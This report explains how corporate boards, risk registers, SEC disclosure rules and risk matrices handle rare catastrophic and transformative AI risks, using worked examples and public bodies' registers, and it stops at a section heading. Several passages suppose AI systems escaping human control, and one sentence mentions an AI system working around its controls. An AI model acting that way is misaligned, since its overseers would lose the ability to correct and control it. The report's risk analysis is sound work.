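# How Corporate Boards Oversee Low-Probability, Transformative AI Risks

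## What boards do about risk and where they record it

A company's shareholders elect a board of directors, usually about ten people, to supervise the executives who run the company. Part of the job is risk oversight, which means checking that management identifies and handles dangers that could badly damage the business. Directors do not manage those dangers themselves. Most of the risks that artificial intelligence has added are of a familiar kind, such as a chatbot that gives customers wrong advice or an employee who feeds confidential data to an outside model. Companies have procedures for risks of that size, but two other kinds of scenario fit those procedures less easily.

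In a catastrophic scenario, AI contributes to mass death, vast damage or loss of human control over AI systems. For example, a small group could use an AI model to design a pathogen and release it, killing millions of people. In a transformative scenario, AI remakes whole industries or the economy within years, whether or not anything goes wrong. For example, if AI systems came to do most accounting work at a hundredth of the current price, clients would save money, but an accounting firm that bills by the hour would lose its business even though no system malfunctioned and nobody broke a law.

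Companies tend to treat both scenarios as low-probability risks, but people who work on AI dispute that the probability is low. The heads of some AI developers (the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models) have publicly put the chance of catastrophe at ten percent or more, and many researchers expect AI to transform the economy. There are no past cases that could settle how likely either scenario is.

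### Directors, committees and executives

Most directors of large public companies serve part-time and either have a main job elsewhere or are retired. Boards typically meet four to ten times a year, with extra calls in a crisis. Item 407 of Regulation S-K, the main US rulebook on what companies must tell investors outside the financial statements, requires companies to report how many meetings their board and its main committees held in the past year. They must also name any director who attended fewer than 75 percent of those meetings, according to eCFR's *§ 229.407 (Item 407) Corporate governance*.

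Boards reserve a few decisions for themselves. Law and company bylaws specify some of these in advance, such as appointing the chief executive and approving the financial statements, according to Saylor Academy's open textbook *The Board of Directors*. They give much less guidance on when directors should stop supervising and step in, for instance to remove the chief executive or veto a large investment. This matters for rare risks because a board that waits for clear evidence of harm may act too late to change the outcome.

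The Lipton Archive's *Risk Management and the Board of Directors* (2021), a memo from the New York law firm Wachtell Lipton, tells directors that they cannot and should not run day-to-day risk management. They should actively monitor the main risks, use committees, and document their monitoring in minutes. They should also require the chief executive and senior executives to make risk management a priority. Another edition of the memo, Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Risk Management and the Board of Directors*, traces the pressure on boards to several sources, including stock exchange rules, investors and the US Department of Justice. Directors who ignore their oversight duties can also be held personally liable, but only in extreme cases.

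Executives are generally responsible for managing risks. The audit committee, a group of independent directors, oversees the company's accounts. At companies listed on the New York Stock Exchange, it must also discuss the company's policies for assessing and managing risk. Large banks must have a separate risk committee. Other companies may set one up or assign particular subjects to a technology or safety committee. The full board hears reports from its committees and usually oversees the risks that affect strategy itself.

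Almost everything directors know about these risks comes from management. Before each meeting they receive papers, often hundreds of pages long, written by executives and their staff. Internal auditors can report directly to the audit committee, and a board can hire its own experts, but someone must first suspect there is something to look for.

### One risk on its way to the board

Companies differ in the details, but an invented case can show the route a risk usually takes. A company makes synthetic DNA to order for laboratories and uses an AI system to process the orders. An analyst on the screening team notices that a customer could use a chatbot to split a dangerous genetic sequence into harmless-looking pieces, and that the company's system would approve every piece.

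The analyst's unit reports its risks every quarter on a form from head office. The form has boxes for supply delays, staff turnover, data breaches and the like, but no obvious box for a danger that falls mainly on people outside the company. The analyst's manager may also regard such a danger as a problem for governments, or may not want to raise an alarm over something that has never happened. This is the first point at which the risk can go unreported. If nobody enters it on the form, no one further up will hear of it, and there will be no record that it was left out.

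Suppose the manager does report it. The team in charge of enterprise risk management, the company-wide process for gathering and ranking risks, enters it in the risk register, a list that usually gives each risk an owner, a likelihood score, an impact score and a planned response. The scores commonly run from one to five. The team gives the DNA risk a one for likelihood and a five for impact, and multiplies them to get five. The loss of an important supplier, at four for likelihood and three for impact, scores twelve. Whether such scores make sense for rare events is a separate and difficult question. Because space in the register is limited, the team may also merge the entry into a broader one, such as "misuse of products" or "AI and cyber risk". The risk is then still formally in the register, but nobody could tell from that line what the analyst saw.

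The executive risk committee, which includes the finance chief, the general counsel and the heads of the business units, then chooses perhaps ten or fifteen risks for the board. If the cut-off score is ten, the supplier risk reaches the board and the DNA risk does not. Executives can override the scores. They can also lower them, because many companies report the risk that remains after existing controls. The person who judges those controls is often the one who runs them, in this case the head of screening, who would say that screening works.

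If the risk passes earlier screening, it reaches a board committee as a line in a colored chart or a page in the board pack. The chair and the company secretary decide how much time it gets. It may sit in an appendix that no one opens at the meeting, or the committee may discuss it for ten minutes and then tell the full board only that it "reviewed the top risks". Minutes usually record the subject of a discussion but little of its content, so even someone who reads them may not learn whether the directors asked any questions.

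The last step is publication in the annual report, but a statement in the report is weak evidence of what directors know. Lawyers and finance staff draft the risk section from the register, last year's text, competitors' reports and legal advice. They apply a legal test of what matters to investors, so they may leave out a risk that the board discussed at length. Lawyers also sometimes add a paragraph on AI because other companies have one, even though the risk was never entered in the register or discussed by the executive committee or the board.

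Companies have a faster channel for things that have already gone wrong. Escalation rules tell staff which incidents to report up the chain immediately, such as any breach that exposes more than a set number of customer records. These rules use thresholds of actual damage, so they will not catch the possible disaster that the analyst in the example has identified.

### What companies must publish

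Outsiders rarely see registers or board papers. Three kinds of published text stand in for them, and each answers to a different rule.

Risk factors are the section of a US annual report (Form 10-K) or share prospectus (part of Form S-1) that lists what could make the investment risky. Item 105 of Regulation S-K, which governs the section, has called for "material" factors since 2020, when that term replaced "most significant". According to National Law Review, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) hoped the change would make the section more company-specific and less generic. FindLaw's *§ 17.229.105 (Item 105) Risk factors* states that the company must write the section in plain English and, in a prospectus, place it near the front. The rule also discourages companies from listing risks that could apply to any company, and requires them to put any they do list at the end of the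 section, under the heading "General Risk Factors".

That last provision applies to catastrophic and transformative scenarios. A pandemic or sudden economic upheaval would hit nearly every company, so a supermarket chain's lawyers can reasonably treat it as a generic risk and leave it out. An AI developer doesn't have that justification, because its own product could be the cause.

A company must describe its board's role in risk oversight in the proxy statement, which shareholders receive before the annual meeting. The SEC introduced this requirement in December 2009, after the financial crisis, in *Proxy Disclosure Enhancements*. Under Item 407(h), the company must explain how far its directors are involved in overseeing risk, for instance by describing how they organize the work, and how this affects the board's leadership structure. Because the requirement concerns procedure, a company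 can satisfy it by explaining that the audit committee reviews risk every quarter, without naming any risk. In 2022, SEC staff sent about three dozen letters asking companies to expand the description, according to *Staff Comments* (2023), published by the legal news site TheCorporateCounsel.net. Among other things, the staff asked whether and why a board would oversee certain material risks, such as cybersecurity, directly rather than through a committee.

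British law comes closer to requiring a judgment from the directors. The Companies Act 2006 obliges all but small companies to publish a strategic report describing the principal risks and uncertainties facing the business. Under the UK Corporate Governance Code, boards of companies with a main listing in London should also carry out a robust assessment of principal and emerging risks and explain how the company manages them. Companies may depart from the code if they explain why. Principal risks under the code include those that might threaten the business model, future performance, solvency, liquidity or reputation, and boards should weigh impact, probability and timescale when deciding which risks are principal. A transformative scenario that would destroy a company's business model within ten years fits this description well, but a catastrophe fits it only through its effect on the company.

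### The SEC's proposals of 2026

As of early December 2026, the US rules on risk factors and on the board's role in risk oversight still apply, but in May the SEC proposed to exempt most companies from disclosing risk factors. Only "large accelerated filers" would keep full disclosure duties. To qualify as one, a company would need publicly held shares worth at least $2 billion, up from $700 million, and at least five years of reporting to the SEC, up from one. All other companies would get the relief that small companies have now, which includes the exemption from risk factor disclosure, according to Gibson Dunn's *SEC Proposes Amendments to Streamline and Recalibrate Filer Status Determinations* (2026).

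The SEC's fact sheet *Enhancing the Public Company Reporting Framework* (2026) reports that about 81 percent of the 5,976 companies that filed on domestic forms in 2024 would qualify for reduced disclosure. The SEC answers the criticism that investors would be left uninformed by noting that the remaining 19 percent account for 93.5 percent of the value of publicly held shares.

Georgiev (2026), a law professor at the University of Miami, objected in a comment letter that many of the exempt companies would be neither small nor new to public reporting. The five-year condition would exempt GE Vernova, a power equipment maker with about 75,000 employees and $144 billion in publicly held shares, because it separated from General Electric too recently. Georgiev counts about 1,386 companies that would move from full to reduced disclosure.

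The same five-year condition would apply to AI developers that go public, whatever their size. By June 2026, SpaceX, which owns the developer xAI, was days from listing, Anthropic had filed for an offering at a valuation of $965 billion, and OpenAI had filed confidentially (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI files confidentially for IPO as AI rivals race to list*). The exemption covers periodic reports, so their prospectuses would still need risk factors, but the section would be optional in their annual reports for the next five years. Some companies would probably keep it anyway. Gibson Dunn notes that many small companies include risk factors voluntarily because a published warning can help in a lawsuit.

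The exemptions in Gibson Dunn's summary do not cover Item 407(h). If the SEC adopted the plan unchanged, a company could describe how its board oversees risk without naming any of the risks in its annual report.

Other SEC proposals relate to the subject indirectly. Pulitzer Center's *U.S. Regulator Proposes Another Blow to Corporate Transparency* describes the SEC's September proposal to withdraw the federal rule that requires companies to put shareholders' proposals to a vote. Investors have used such proposals to demand reports on AI. In November the SEC proposed to simplify executive pay disclosure. The list of provisions to amend in its *Executive Compensation Disclosure Reform* (2026) does not include Item 105 or Item 407.

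None of these is law yet. Comments on the May plan were due by July 20, according to the SEC's *Enhancement of Emerging Growth Company Accommodations and Simplification of Filer Status* (2026). Morrison Foerster's November 18 alert, *SEC Proposes Executive and Director Compensation Disclosure Reforms* (2026), noted that many of the recent proposals were not final and advised companies to prepare their 2027 proxy statements under the existing rules.

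The SEC's review of Regulation S-K as a whole may bring a further change. In *SEC Chair Atkins on Reforming Regulation S-K*, the agency's chairman, Paul Atkins, complained that the regulation leads companies to disclose a lot of immaterial detail along with what investors need. *SEC Chairman Atkins Talks “Risk Factors” Reform*, by the lawyer Broc Romanek, summarizes a February speech in which Atkins said the risk factors section could serve either to tell investors what worries managers most or to protect the company in court. For the first purpose, he suggested a shared list of risks common to most companies, which each company could refer to. For the second, he suggested protecting companies from liability for leaving out publicized events "reasonably likely to affect most companies". Either idea would give companies that merely use AI good grounds to stop writing about an economy-wide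 AI transformation in their own words.

### How the law weighs an uncertain event

A risk belongs in the risk factors if it is material, meaning that a reasonable investor would probably consider the information important. The leading authority on events that may never happen is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Basic, Inc. v. Levinson* (1988). Basic, a manufacturer, had publicly denied that it was in merger talks when it was. NYU Law's *Basic Inc. v. Levinson* recounts that shareholders who sold after the denials missed the higher merger price and sued. The Court had to decide when merger talks that might still fail become material.

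The Court adopted a test from an earlier appeals court decision, in a passage that Open Textbooks for Hong Kong reprints. The test is to weigh the probability that the event will occur against its expected magnitude "in light of the totality of the company activity". NYU Law's summary describes this as multiplying the two, but the Court spoke of balancing them. It declined to draw a fixed line, such as the moment when the two sides agree on a price, and set no number above which an event counts.

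Multiplying probability by magnitude still gives a rough sense of the result. For a company worth $40 billion, a 30 percent chance of a takeover at a premium of $10 billion has an expected value of $3 billion, or 7.5 percent of the company, and any investor would want to know about it. A one-in-a-thousand chance of an AI catastrophe that bankrupts the company has an expected cost to shareholders of $40 million, or 0.1 percent. If the same catastrophe would cost the rest of the world $10 trillion, the expected cost to society is $10 billion, 250 times the figure for shareholders. The shareholders' expected loss is still $40 million, because they cannot lose more than the value of their shares.

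So the test counts only investors' losses on that one company. Deaths and damage elsewhere count only to the extent that they hurt the company through lawsuits, fines or lost sales. The test also leaves out those investors' losses on their other holdings. Many people hold shares in hundreds of companies through a fund, and a catastrophe that began at one could lower the value of the rest. Georgiev points out in his letter that existing law does not judge materiality across a portfolio. He is objecting to the SEC's 93.5 percent figure, which makes sense only for the market as a whole, but his point also applies to a disaster that spreads beyond the company where it starts.

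Under the test, a company may still have to disclose a remote event if the potential loss is large enough. Bankruptcy is the largest loss a shareholder can suffer, so a company whose own executives put the odds of disaster at one in ten would struggle to argue that the risk is immaterial. Materiality therefore depends heavily on the probability, which *Basic* gives little help in estimating. Board resolutions, instructions to bankers and meetings between the two sides show how far merger talks have progressed. A company trying to estimate the odds of an AI catastrophe has no comparable evidence.

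### Three meanings of "register"

The question of whether a company's procedures can register a scenario has three possible meanings, and a yes to one does not imply a yes to the others.

- **The scenario is written down.** It appears in the risk register, a board paper or a filing, in words specific enough to recognize. At the DNA company, this would be an entry on customers who use AI to evade screening.
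- **The scenario is assessed.** Someone with responsibility for it has worked out how it could happen, how likely it is, what it would cost and whom it would hurt. The DNA company might pay outside biologists to try to order a dangerous sequence in pieces, and report the result to the board.
- **The scenario changes a decision.** The company does something that it would not otherwise have done. It might stop its AI system from approving certain orders without a human check, and accept the lost sales.

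Published documents show what a company has written about a risk more reliably than they show whether its board has assessed it. A company can list a risk factor without having assessed the risk. A proxy statement can name the committee responsible for an assessment, but it doesn't show that the committee carried one out. When a British company reports its principal risks, its board is stating that it has assessed them, though the report seldom shows how.

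Evidence that a scenario changed a decision is the hardest to find, because outsiders usually see the action but not the reason for it. The DNA company, for example, might have added its human check because a customer complained about a wrong delivery. A board may also study a scenario carefully and decide to change nothing, which looks like neglect from outside. Telling these cases apart requires a document that links the scenario to the choice, such as minutes, internal emails or testimony, and such documents mostly become public only after something has gone wrong.

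## Can a risk register score a rare catastrophe?

Risk managers usually plot a risk register's likelihood and impact scores on a five-by-five grid called a risk matrix. Staff place each risk in a box, often during a workshop, and the box's color or the product of the two scores determines how much attention the risk gets.

At the invented DNA company, a danger that could kill millions scored five and the loss of a supplier scored twelve. Real registers contain the same pattern. City of Glasgow College's *Review of Strategic Risk Register* (2026) rates a failure of corporate governance five for impact and one for probability, which multiply to a score of five. It rates failure to attract and keep suitable staff four for each, for a score of sixteen. The staffing problem may well deserve more of the board's time, but the board cannot tell that from the scores alone, which become less reliable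 as events become rarer and larger.

### What COSO and ISO 31000 ask for

Two voluntary frameworks shape how large companies manage risk, and neither requires a five-by-five matrix. COSO, a committee of American accounting, auditing and finance associations, revised its enterprise risk management framework in 2017. The International Organization for Standardization revised its guidelines, ISO 31000, in 2018.

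COSO asks managers to assess the severity of each risk, normally by its likelihood and impact. When setting priorities, they should also consider how fast the risk would strike, how long its effects would last and how well the organization could recover. ISO 31000 warns that highly uncertain events are hard to quantify, which is a particular problem when the consequences are severe, and recommends a combination of techniques for such events. A company that only multiplies likelihood by impact and ranks the results does less than either framework suggests.

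Neither framework, however, offers a way to estimate the probability of something that has never happened. Both also define risk by its effect on the organization's own objectives. Unless a company has made the safety of outsiders one of its objectives, harm to them counts only to the extent that it harms the company.

### A breach and a catastrophe compared

Suppose a company worth $20 billion lists two AI risks in its register: an ordinary data breach and a catastrophe that would wipe out the company's whole value.

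| | Data breach | AI catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Chance in any year | 20% | 0.5% |
| Loss to the company | $50 million | $20 billion |
| Likelihood × impact score | 4 × 3 = 12 | 1 × 5 = 5 |
| Expected loss per year | $10 million | $100 million |
| Chance of at least one in ten years | 89% | 4.9% |

The breach scores well above the catastrophe, but the catastrophe's expected loss (its probability multiplied by its cost) is ten times as large. The two methods rank the risks differently because the scores are labels for bands, not amounts. The catastrophe would cost 400 times as much as the breach, yet its impact score is less than twice as high. The breach is 40 times as likely, and its likelihood score is four times as high. Scoring shrinks both gaps, but shrinks the gap in cost far more.

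The catastrophe has the larger expected loss only if its annual probability is above 0.05 percent, or one in 2,000. Someone who thinks the probability is one in 10,000 can reasonably rank the breach first. But most companies' scales would give the same likelihood score, a one, to both one in 200 and one in 10,000.

The period over which a risk is assessed also matters. An event with a 0.5 percent chance each year is easy to dismiss at an annual review, but the chance that it happens at least once in ten years is 1 − 0.995¹⁰, or about 4.9 percent. This assumes that the annual risk stays constant, which it may not with a technology that changes as fast as AI.

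Organizations also draw the bands in different places. The British government's National Risk Register lists emergencies that could strike the country. Its lowest likelihood score covers anything below 0.2 percent, and the next three bands end at 1, 5 and 25 percent, according to *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026). Officials assess malicious events over two years and all others over five. On that scale the breach, at 36 percent over two years, would score five for likelihood. The catastrophe, if it were an accident, would have a chance of about 2.5 percent over five years and score three. With the same impact scores as before, both risks would now come to fifteen, although neither risk has changed.

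An impact scale can give the same top score to losses of very different sizes. The *AI Strategic Risk Register* of Brent Council, a London local authority, gives its highest financial score, five, to any loss above £2 million. That may suit a council's budget, but a £3 million loss would score the same as a £3 billion one.

### Cox's critique and the defense of the matrix

The best-known mathematical criticism of risk matrices comes from the risk analyst Tony Cox. In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), he wrote that standards bodies had helped spread matrices to fields as different as terrorism analysis and highway construction, but that little research had tested whether they improve decisions.

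Cox's argument is geometric. If a risk's size is its probability times its consequence, risks of equal size lie along a curve when plotted on those two axes, but the boxes of a matrix have straight sides. A single box therefore holds risks of very different sizes, and a risk in a "low" box can be larger than one in a "medium" box. The consultant Talbot (2018), who defends matrices, accepts this limitation. According to Talbot's summary of Cox's paper, a typical matrix may correctly and unambiguously compare less than 10 percent of randomly selected pairs of hazards.

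The errors get worse when the more severe events are also rarer. In a four-box matrix, for example, probability and consequence might both run from 0 to 1, with each divided at 0.5. A risk is "low" if both values are under 0.5 and "medium" if only one is. If probability always equals 0.75 minus consequence, every "medium" risk is smaller than every "low" one. A risk with consequence 0.4 and probability 0.35 is "low", and its true size (probability times consequence) is 0.14. A risk with consequence 0.7 and probability 0.05 is "medium", but its true size is only 0.035. A manager would do better ranking these risks by coin toss, a point that Eight to Late (2009), a blog that explains Cox's proof in plain language, makes about negatively correlated risks in general.

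The matrix overrates the rare, severe event in that example, but the scores underrated the catastrophe when it was compared with the breach. Cox's analysis therefore shows that matrices rank rare, severe risks unreliably, not that they always underrate them. Companies' matrices tend to score catastrophes too low because losses range from thousands of dollars to billions, while the impact scale stops at five.

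Practitioners have answered that critics blame the tool for how people use it. Talbot (2023), in *What's wrong with risk matrices?*, argues that looking at a matrix in isolation is as bad as trusting a probability distribution without examining its inputs. A matrix displays complicated information in a small space, and Talbot finds it very effective for getting quick results from a workshop with a good facilitator. Users who are inexperienced, biased or pursuing an agenda can get misleading ratings from it.

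This defense is fair for everyday risks, where the people in the room have seen similar events and can correct an implausible score. It is much weaker for an AI catastrophe, because even a skilled facilitator has to choose a likelihood score that nobody in the workshop has the experience to correct. The exercise's value would then come from the discussion, which the register usually doesn't record.

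*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) lists 24 faults and recommends replacing matrices with fully quantitative methods. The company above would then estimate a range for the catastrophe's probability. If that range were 0.05 to 5 percent a year, the expected annual loss would be $10 million to $1 billion. The board would at least see that the uncertainty is enormous, which a score of five hides.

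Probability estimates can also mislead when the risk involves an adversary. *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (Brown and Cox, 2011) argues that methods built for engineered systems don't suit terrorism, because attackers gather information and study their options before they act. A person who wants to misuse an AI model likewise looks for the weakest point in its safeguards, so a probability estimated from past attempts may be out of date as soon as the company publishes or acts on it. The same problem would arise with an AI system that worked around its controls.

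### Harm that falls on other people

So far the comparison has counted only the company's own loss. Suppose the catastrophe would also cost society $2 trillion. At a probability of 0.5 percent a year, the expected harm to society is $10 billion a year. The company's expected loss is still $100 million a year, or 1 percent of the harm to society, because it can't lose more than the $20 billion it is worth.

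Limited liability is part of the reason. Shareholders can lose what they invested, but creditors and victims normally can't claim the shareholders' houses or savings. The company may owe the full damages if a court holds it responsible, but once its assets are gone, victims can collect only from any insurance, which has its own limits.

This affects how much a company would rationally spend on prevention. A safeguard that halves the chance of the catastrophe, from 0.5 to 0.25 percent a year, would save the company an expected $50 million a year and society an expected $5 billion. If the safeguard cost $200 million a year, a board that considered only the company's finances would reject it, even though its expected benefit to society would be 25 times its cost. Better scoring would not change that decision, because the company's own calculation is correct.

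Some investors and scholars argue that shareholders with stakes in many companies should see the matter differently, because they bear much of the damage that one company does to the others. Suppose an investor holds 1 percent of every listed company, and $500 billion of the $2 trillion falls on listed companies other than the one responsible. The investor loses $200 million on that company and $5 billion on the rest. Such an investor, often called a universal owner, would want the $200 million safeguard. On this argument, a board that maximizes the value of its own company can act against the interests of most of its shareholders.

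The argument has some weight with investors but limited force in a boardroom. In 2024 the Delaware Court of Chancery dismissed a suit claiming that Meta's directors owed duties to shareholders as owners of diversified portfolios. The court held that directors serve shareholders as investors in that company. The legal test of materiality is also limited to the company. Founders with large voting stakes are often not diversified. Even a perfectly diversified investor has no financial stake in the deaths of people who own no shares, and might favor fast development if AI was expected to raise profits across the market. Universal ownership therefore narrows the gap between private and social loss, mainly by giving investors a stake in damage to other businesses.

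### Why some scenarios never get a score

Many scenarios are left out of the register before anyone scores them, some because they fall beyond the company's planning horizon. A company that scores risks against a three-year business plan has little reason to list a change it expects in year six, even if preparing for it would take five years. This affects transformative scenarios most. The accounting firm in the earlier example might need to retrain its staff and change how it charges clients long before AI takes its business, while its annual results still look healthy.

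Other risks drop out because they don't fit the register's format. The University of East Anglia's *Risk Management Policy* calls for each entry to list an owner and existing controls, and companies' registers commonly do the same. The head of information security can own the risk of a breach and list encryption and staff training as controls. But nobody at a supermarket chain can prevent another company's AI model from escaping human control, so the risk team may leave the scenario out or replace it with a risk the chain can manage, such as dependence on an AI supplier.

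The narrower entry is still useful. A supermarket cannot prevent a catastrophe elsewhere, but it can make sure it could distribute food for a month without its AI systems, and it can name an owner for that task. An AI developer has less excuse for leaving the owner and control boxes empty, because it can test a model, delay it, restrict who may use it or decide not to train it.

Missing loss data creates a different problem. An insurer can estimate the frequency of warehouse fires from thousands of past claims, but companies have no record of AI catastrophes. People in a workshop easily treat "it has never happened" as evidence that a catastrophe is very unlikely, but the strength of that evidence depends on the length of the record. If the annual risk were 53 percent, there would still be a 5 percent chance of four years without a catastrophe. Ruling out an annual risk of 0.5 percent by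 the same 5 percent standard would take about 600 years without a catastrophe, with the same technology. This does not mean that the risk is 53 percent. But the record is far too short to support a low score, which has to rest instead on an argument about how AI systems and their safeguards work.

Registers also list risks one by one, while a single AI event could set off many of them together. Suppose a company's register has ten entries, each with a 5 percent annual chance of a $1 billion loss, and the company can survive four such losses in a year but not five. If the ten risks are independent, the chance of five or more losses in a year is about one in 16,000. If they all depend on the same AI model and fail together, the chance is one in 20. The register would show the same entries and the same total expected loss of $500 million a year in both cases.

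### Do the usual remedies work?

Some companies add a third score for velocity, or how quickly a risk would do its damage once it began. This follows COSO's advice, and it is useful for planning, since a company can't improvise a response to something that unfolds in an hour. But it doesn't reliably correct the ranking. If the catastrophe in the worked example gets five for velocity and the breach gets four, the totals are 25 and 48, and the breach still leads. If the breach gets two instead, the totals are 25 and 24, and the catastrophe leads. The order then depends on how fast the breach is judged to unfold, which has little to do with how much either event matters. A velocity score would also lower the ranking of a transformation that takes several years, even though it might end the business just as surely.

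A simpler change is to send every risk that scores a five for impact to the board, whatever its likelihood. The DNA risk would then have gone past the executive committee to the board. But the rule doesn't cover harm to outsiders unless the company counts that harm in the impact score, and executives can avoid the rule by scoring the impact as a four.

Other organizations keep a separate list of emerging risks, which they understand too poorly to score. The UK government's *Chronic Risks Analysis*, published in July 2025, is a national example. It covers 26 long-term problems, including AI, for which officials judged that "traditional, probabilistic impact assessments" work less well. It describes evidence, vulnerabilities and possible futures, but gives no likelihood or impact scores. A list like this removes the need to invent a probability. In a company, however, the risks on it can go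 years without a budget or a deadline, because executives have to answer only for the risks with scores.

In a scenario exercise, people work through an event as if it were happening. The same British document describes a method for organizations. A mixed group picks several chronic risks, writes short scenarios in which those risks combine, and keeps the most challenging one. The group then follows its consequences from one year ahead to twenty years and beyond, and decides what to change, what to continue and what to begin closing down. The method addresses short planning horizons and risks that occur together.

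The guidance tells participants to reject nothing as too improbable at the start, but it also warns them against overly utopian or dystopian views and suggests that the facilitator ask about the upside when the discussion turns too pessimistic. That advice is sensible for most subjects, but in a discussion of AI catastrophe it could steer a group away from the scenario before anyone had examined it. The document's example is a modest one, in which AI-designed ransomware spreads while companies cannot hire enough security staff.

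Reverse stress tests begin at the other end. An ordinary stress test takes an event, such as a recession, and calculates the damage. A reverse test assumes that the company has failed and asks what could have caused it. Financial regulators in Britain have required the method from banks and insurers since the years after the 2008 crisis. For the accounting firm, the steps might run as follows:

- Define failure. The firm can't pay its staff and rent if fee income falls by 40 percent and stays there.
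- Look for causes. The loss of a few large clients would not be enough, but cheap AI that does routine audit and tax work would be.
- Find the early signs, such as clients asking for lower fees on work that software now does.
- Decide what to do while the firm still has money, and at which sign to do it.

In a reverse test, the likelihood score comes last, if at all, so a scenario can't be dropped at the start because somebody gave it a likelihood score of one. This makes the test the most promising of the common remedies for transformative scenarios, since it is designed to identify what would make a business model fail.

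The test is weaker on catastrophes because it starts from the company's failure, so it can miss a disaster that the company survives. If a customer of the DNA company made a pathogen and nobody traced the order, millions might die while the company stayed solvent. A board could fix this by working backward from a different end point, such as a mass-casualty event in which its product played a part. Directors may also stop early when a scenario would ruin every company at once, concluding that no amount of capital would save theirs. That may be close to the truth for a supermarket chain, but directors of an AI developer would be ignoring whether their company could prevent the event.

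### What public bodies' registers say about AI

Companies keep their risk registers private, but many public bodies publish theirs, which use the same kinds of scores, owners and controls. Many of these published registers now include AI, mostly as a problem of data protection, security or missed opportunity.

The University of Massachusetts (2025) places AI eighth among 29 risks in its register for the 2026 fiscal year. It defines the risk as an inability to set effective rules for AI and to take advantage of it in teaching, research and work. It rates the likelihood and overall urgency as high, the legal and reputational consequences as medium, and the financial and life-safety consequences as "negligible". Those ratings are reasonable for the risk as defined, since a student who submits an AI-written essay, for example, does not endanger anyone's life. But the definition does not cover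 a collapse in demand for degrees or a dangerous use of AI in a university laboratory.

The Health and Care Professions Council, which regulates British paramedics, physiotherapists and other professions, revised its risk register in 2026. *Strategic risk register review* (Raftery, 2026) proposed placing AI under the "digital roadmap" risk, which has a current score of twelve, or four for impact multiplied by three for likelihood. This is the risk that the regulator will fail to gain the benefits of innovation, and the planned actions include a digital and AI strategy and wider use of Microsoft's Copilot assistant. Executives shortened an initial long list of risks by leaving out areas where the current exposure was "not sufficiently significant" and those they thought operational procedures already covered.

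Other health bodies concentrate on how staff use AI. The Welsh ambulance service rates unauthorized or inappropriate use of tools such as ChatGPT as a high risk, mainly because of data protection and security, according to HTN's *Welsh Ambulance Services board updates on digital KPIs, IG, and risks* (2025). Its board members also supported a special session on AI-driven cyberattacks. NHS England has lowered its risk score for data breaches, partly because of new rules on AI. Marsh and Lester (2026) told its board in *Risk management* that it had also added the risk of an "innovation freeze" if it can't meet the regulations for medical devices that use AI.

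Uniac's *Higher Education Strategic Risk Analysis Report 2025/26* (2026) found something similar in a broader review of higher education. Uniac, an audit service owned by British universities, sorted the risks in 20 universities' strategic registers into 23 themes. AI was not among the most significant themes under its own name, but it came up under IT and under cybersecurity, which had the highest average score before controls (0.81 on a scale from 0 to 1). The share of registers with an IT or digital risk rose from 47 percent in 2023/24 to 80 percent in 2025/26 (Uniac, 2026). Universities are paying more attention to technology, though mostly to its security and upkeep. Heriot-Watt University's *Risk appetite statement 2025* (2025) goes further, naming AI among the "fundamental disruptive changes" facing universities and society. It sets out which risks the university will accept, but does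 not estimate the likelihood or impact of the disruption.

Some risk registers have a category for catastrophes but list no risks in it. The *Corporate Risk Register* (2025) of the Comptroller and Auditor General, Ireland's public audit office, has a row for catastrophic impact, with likelihoods that include "remote". In November 2025 the row was empty, and all 14 of the office's risks were rated lower for impact. An audit office may face no catastrophic risk of its own. The GMC (2026), which regulates British doctors, instead has an entry called "unplanned event". It covers anything that compromises the regulator's systems or exposes it to public challenge, and lists a crisis plan, a pandemic plan and regular tests as controls. An AI disaster would fall under this entry, so the regulator could prepare for some of the consequences without having considered the cause.

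NHS England's registers offer the clearest evidence that an organization's viewpoint changes the score. In March 2026 its board asked why cyberattacks were on the strategic register and a pandemic was not, even though the government rates a pandemic as one of the gravest national risks. Marsh and Lester replied that the national register considers the whole country, while NHS England's registers focus on the organization. They rated the pandemic risk lower because of the preparations already in place. The board's question led staff to move pandemic preparedness up to the operational register, something no adjustment to the scoring had done.

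Unlike company registers, the National Risk Register counts harm to the population, essential services and the economy. It rates a future pandemic as 5 to 25 percent likely over five years and gives it the top score for impact. It also includes a nationwide power failure, which officials consider unlikely but catastrophic. A matrix can therefore display a rare disaster when the people filling it in are responsible for the whole country. However, the government plans for a "reasonable worst-case scenario", which excludes highly unlikely extremes.

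The 2026 edition of the UK's National Risk Register, published on July 14, has no separate score for an AI catastrophe. Officials class AI as a chronic risk and deal with it mainly through its effect on other events. One new entry is a cyberattack on data centers, with a likelihood of 5 to 25 percent and a "moderate" impact of up to 200 deaths, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK’s National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings*. The officials responsible for each entry must now show how chronic risks, including AI, could cause the event or make it worse. Companies could copy this approach, which is a sensible way to catch a cause that affects many entries in a register.

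The *Chronic Risks Analysis* covers bias, disinformation, job losses and crime in its chapter on AI, and notes that advanced models might help someone design a biological weapon, but it has no scenario in which humans lose control of AI. When a member of Parliament asked about that possibility, the Cabinet Office minister Jarvis (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, answered that the technology department keeps its own AI risk register, which includes loss-of-control scenarios. The technology minister Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, wrote that the government was preparing for "very rapid progress with transformative impacts on society and national security", but neither answer included a score.

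A company's internal papers could likewise contain more than its published ones, so a risk's absence from a public register is weak evidence about private registers. Public bodies also differ from companies because they have no share price, the state may rescue them if they fail, and few could lose their whole market to a competitor that uses AI better. Officials may write cautiously because they know that journalists and the public will read what they publish. Apart from Uniac's 20 universities, these registers are single examples, and none comes from an organization that builds advanced AI.

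When competent staff apply the standard method to AI, the resulting risk register entries have an owner, a control and a familiar kind of harm, such as leaked data or missed efficiency gains. A company that uses AI but doesn't develop it will probably produce similar entries if it uses the same forms, unless someone on its board asks for something else.

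## What annual reports say about AI risk

Companies use much the same layout for their annual reports every year, so researchers can count how many write about AI risk and see how the text changes. Before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, few American or British companies mentioned AI as a risk. By 2025, about two in five listed companies in both countries did, including most of the largest ones.

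The new text about AI risk in annual reports mainly covers cyberattacks, regulation, competitors and reputation. Researchers have found far less about AI making a whole business obsolete, and almost nothing about catastrophe. However, they designed their counts for other purposes and could have missed some warnings of both kinds.

### Before and after 2022

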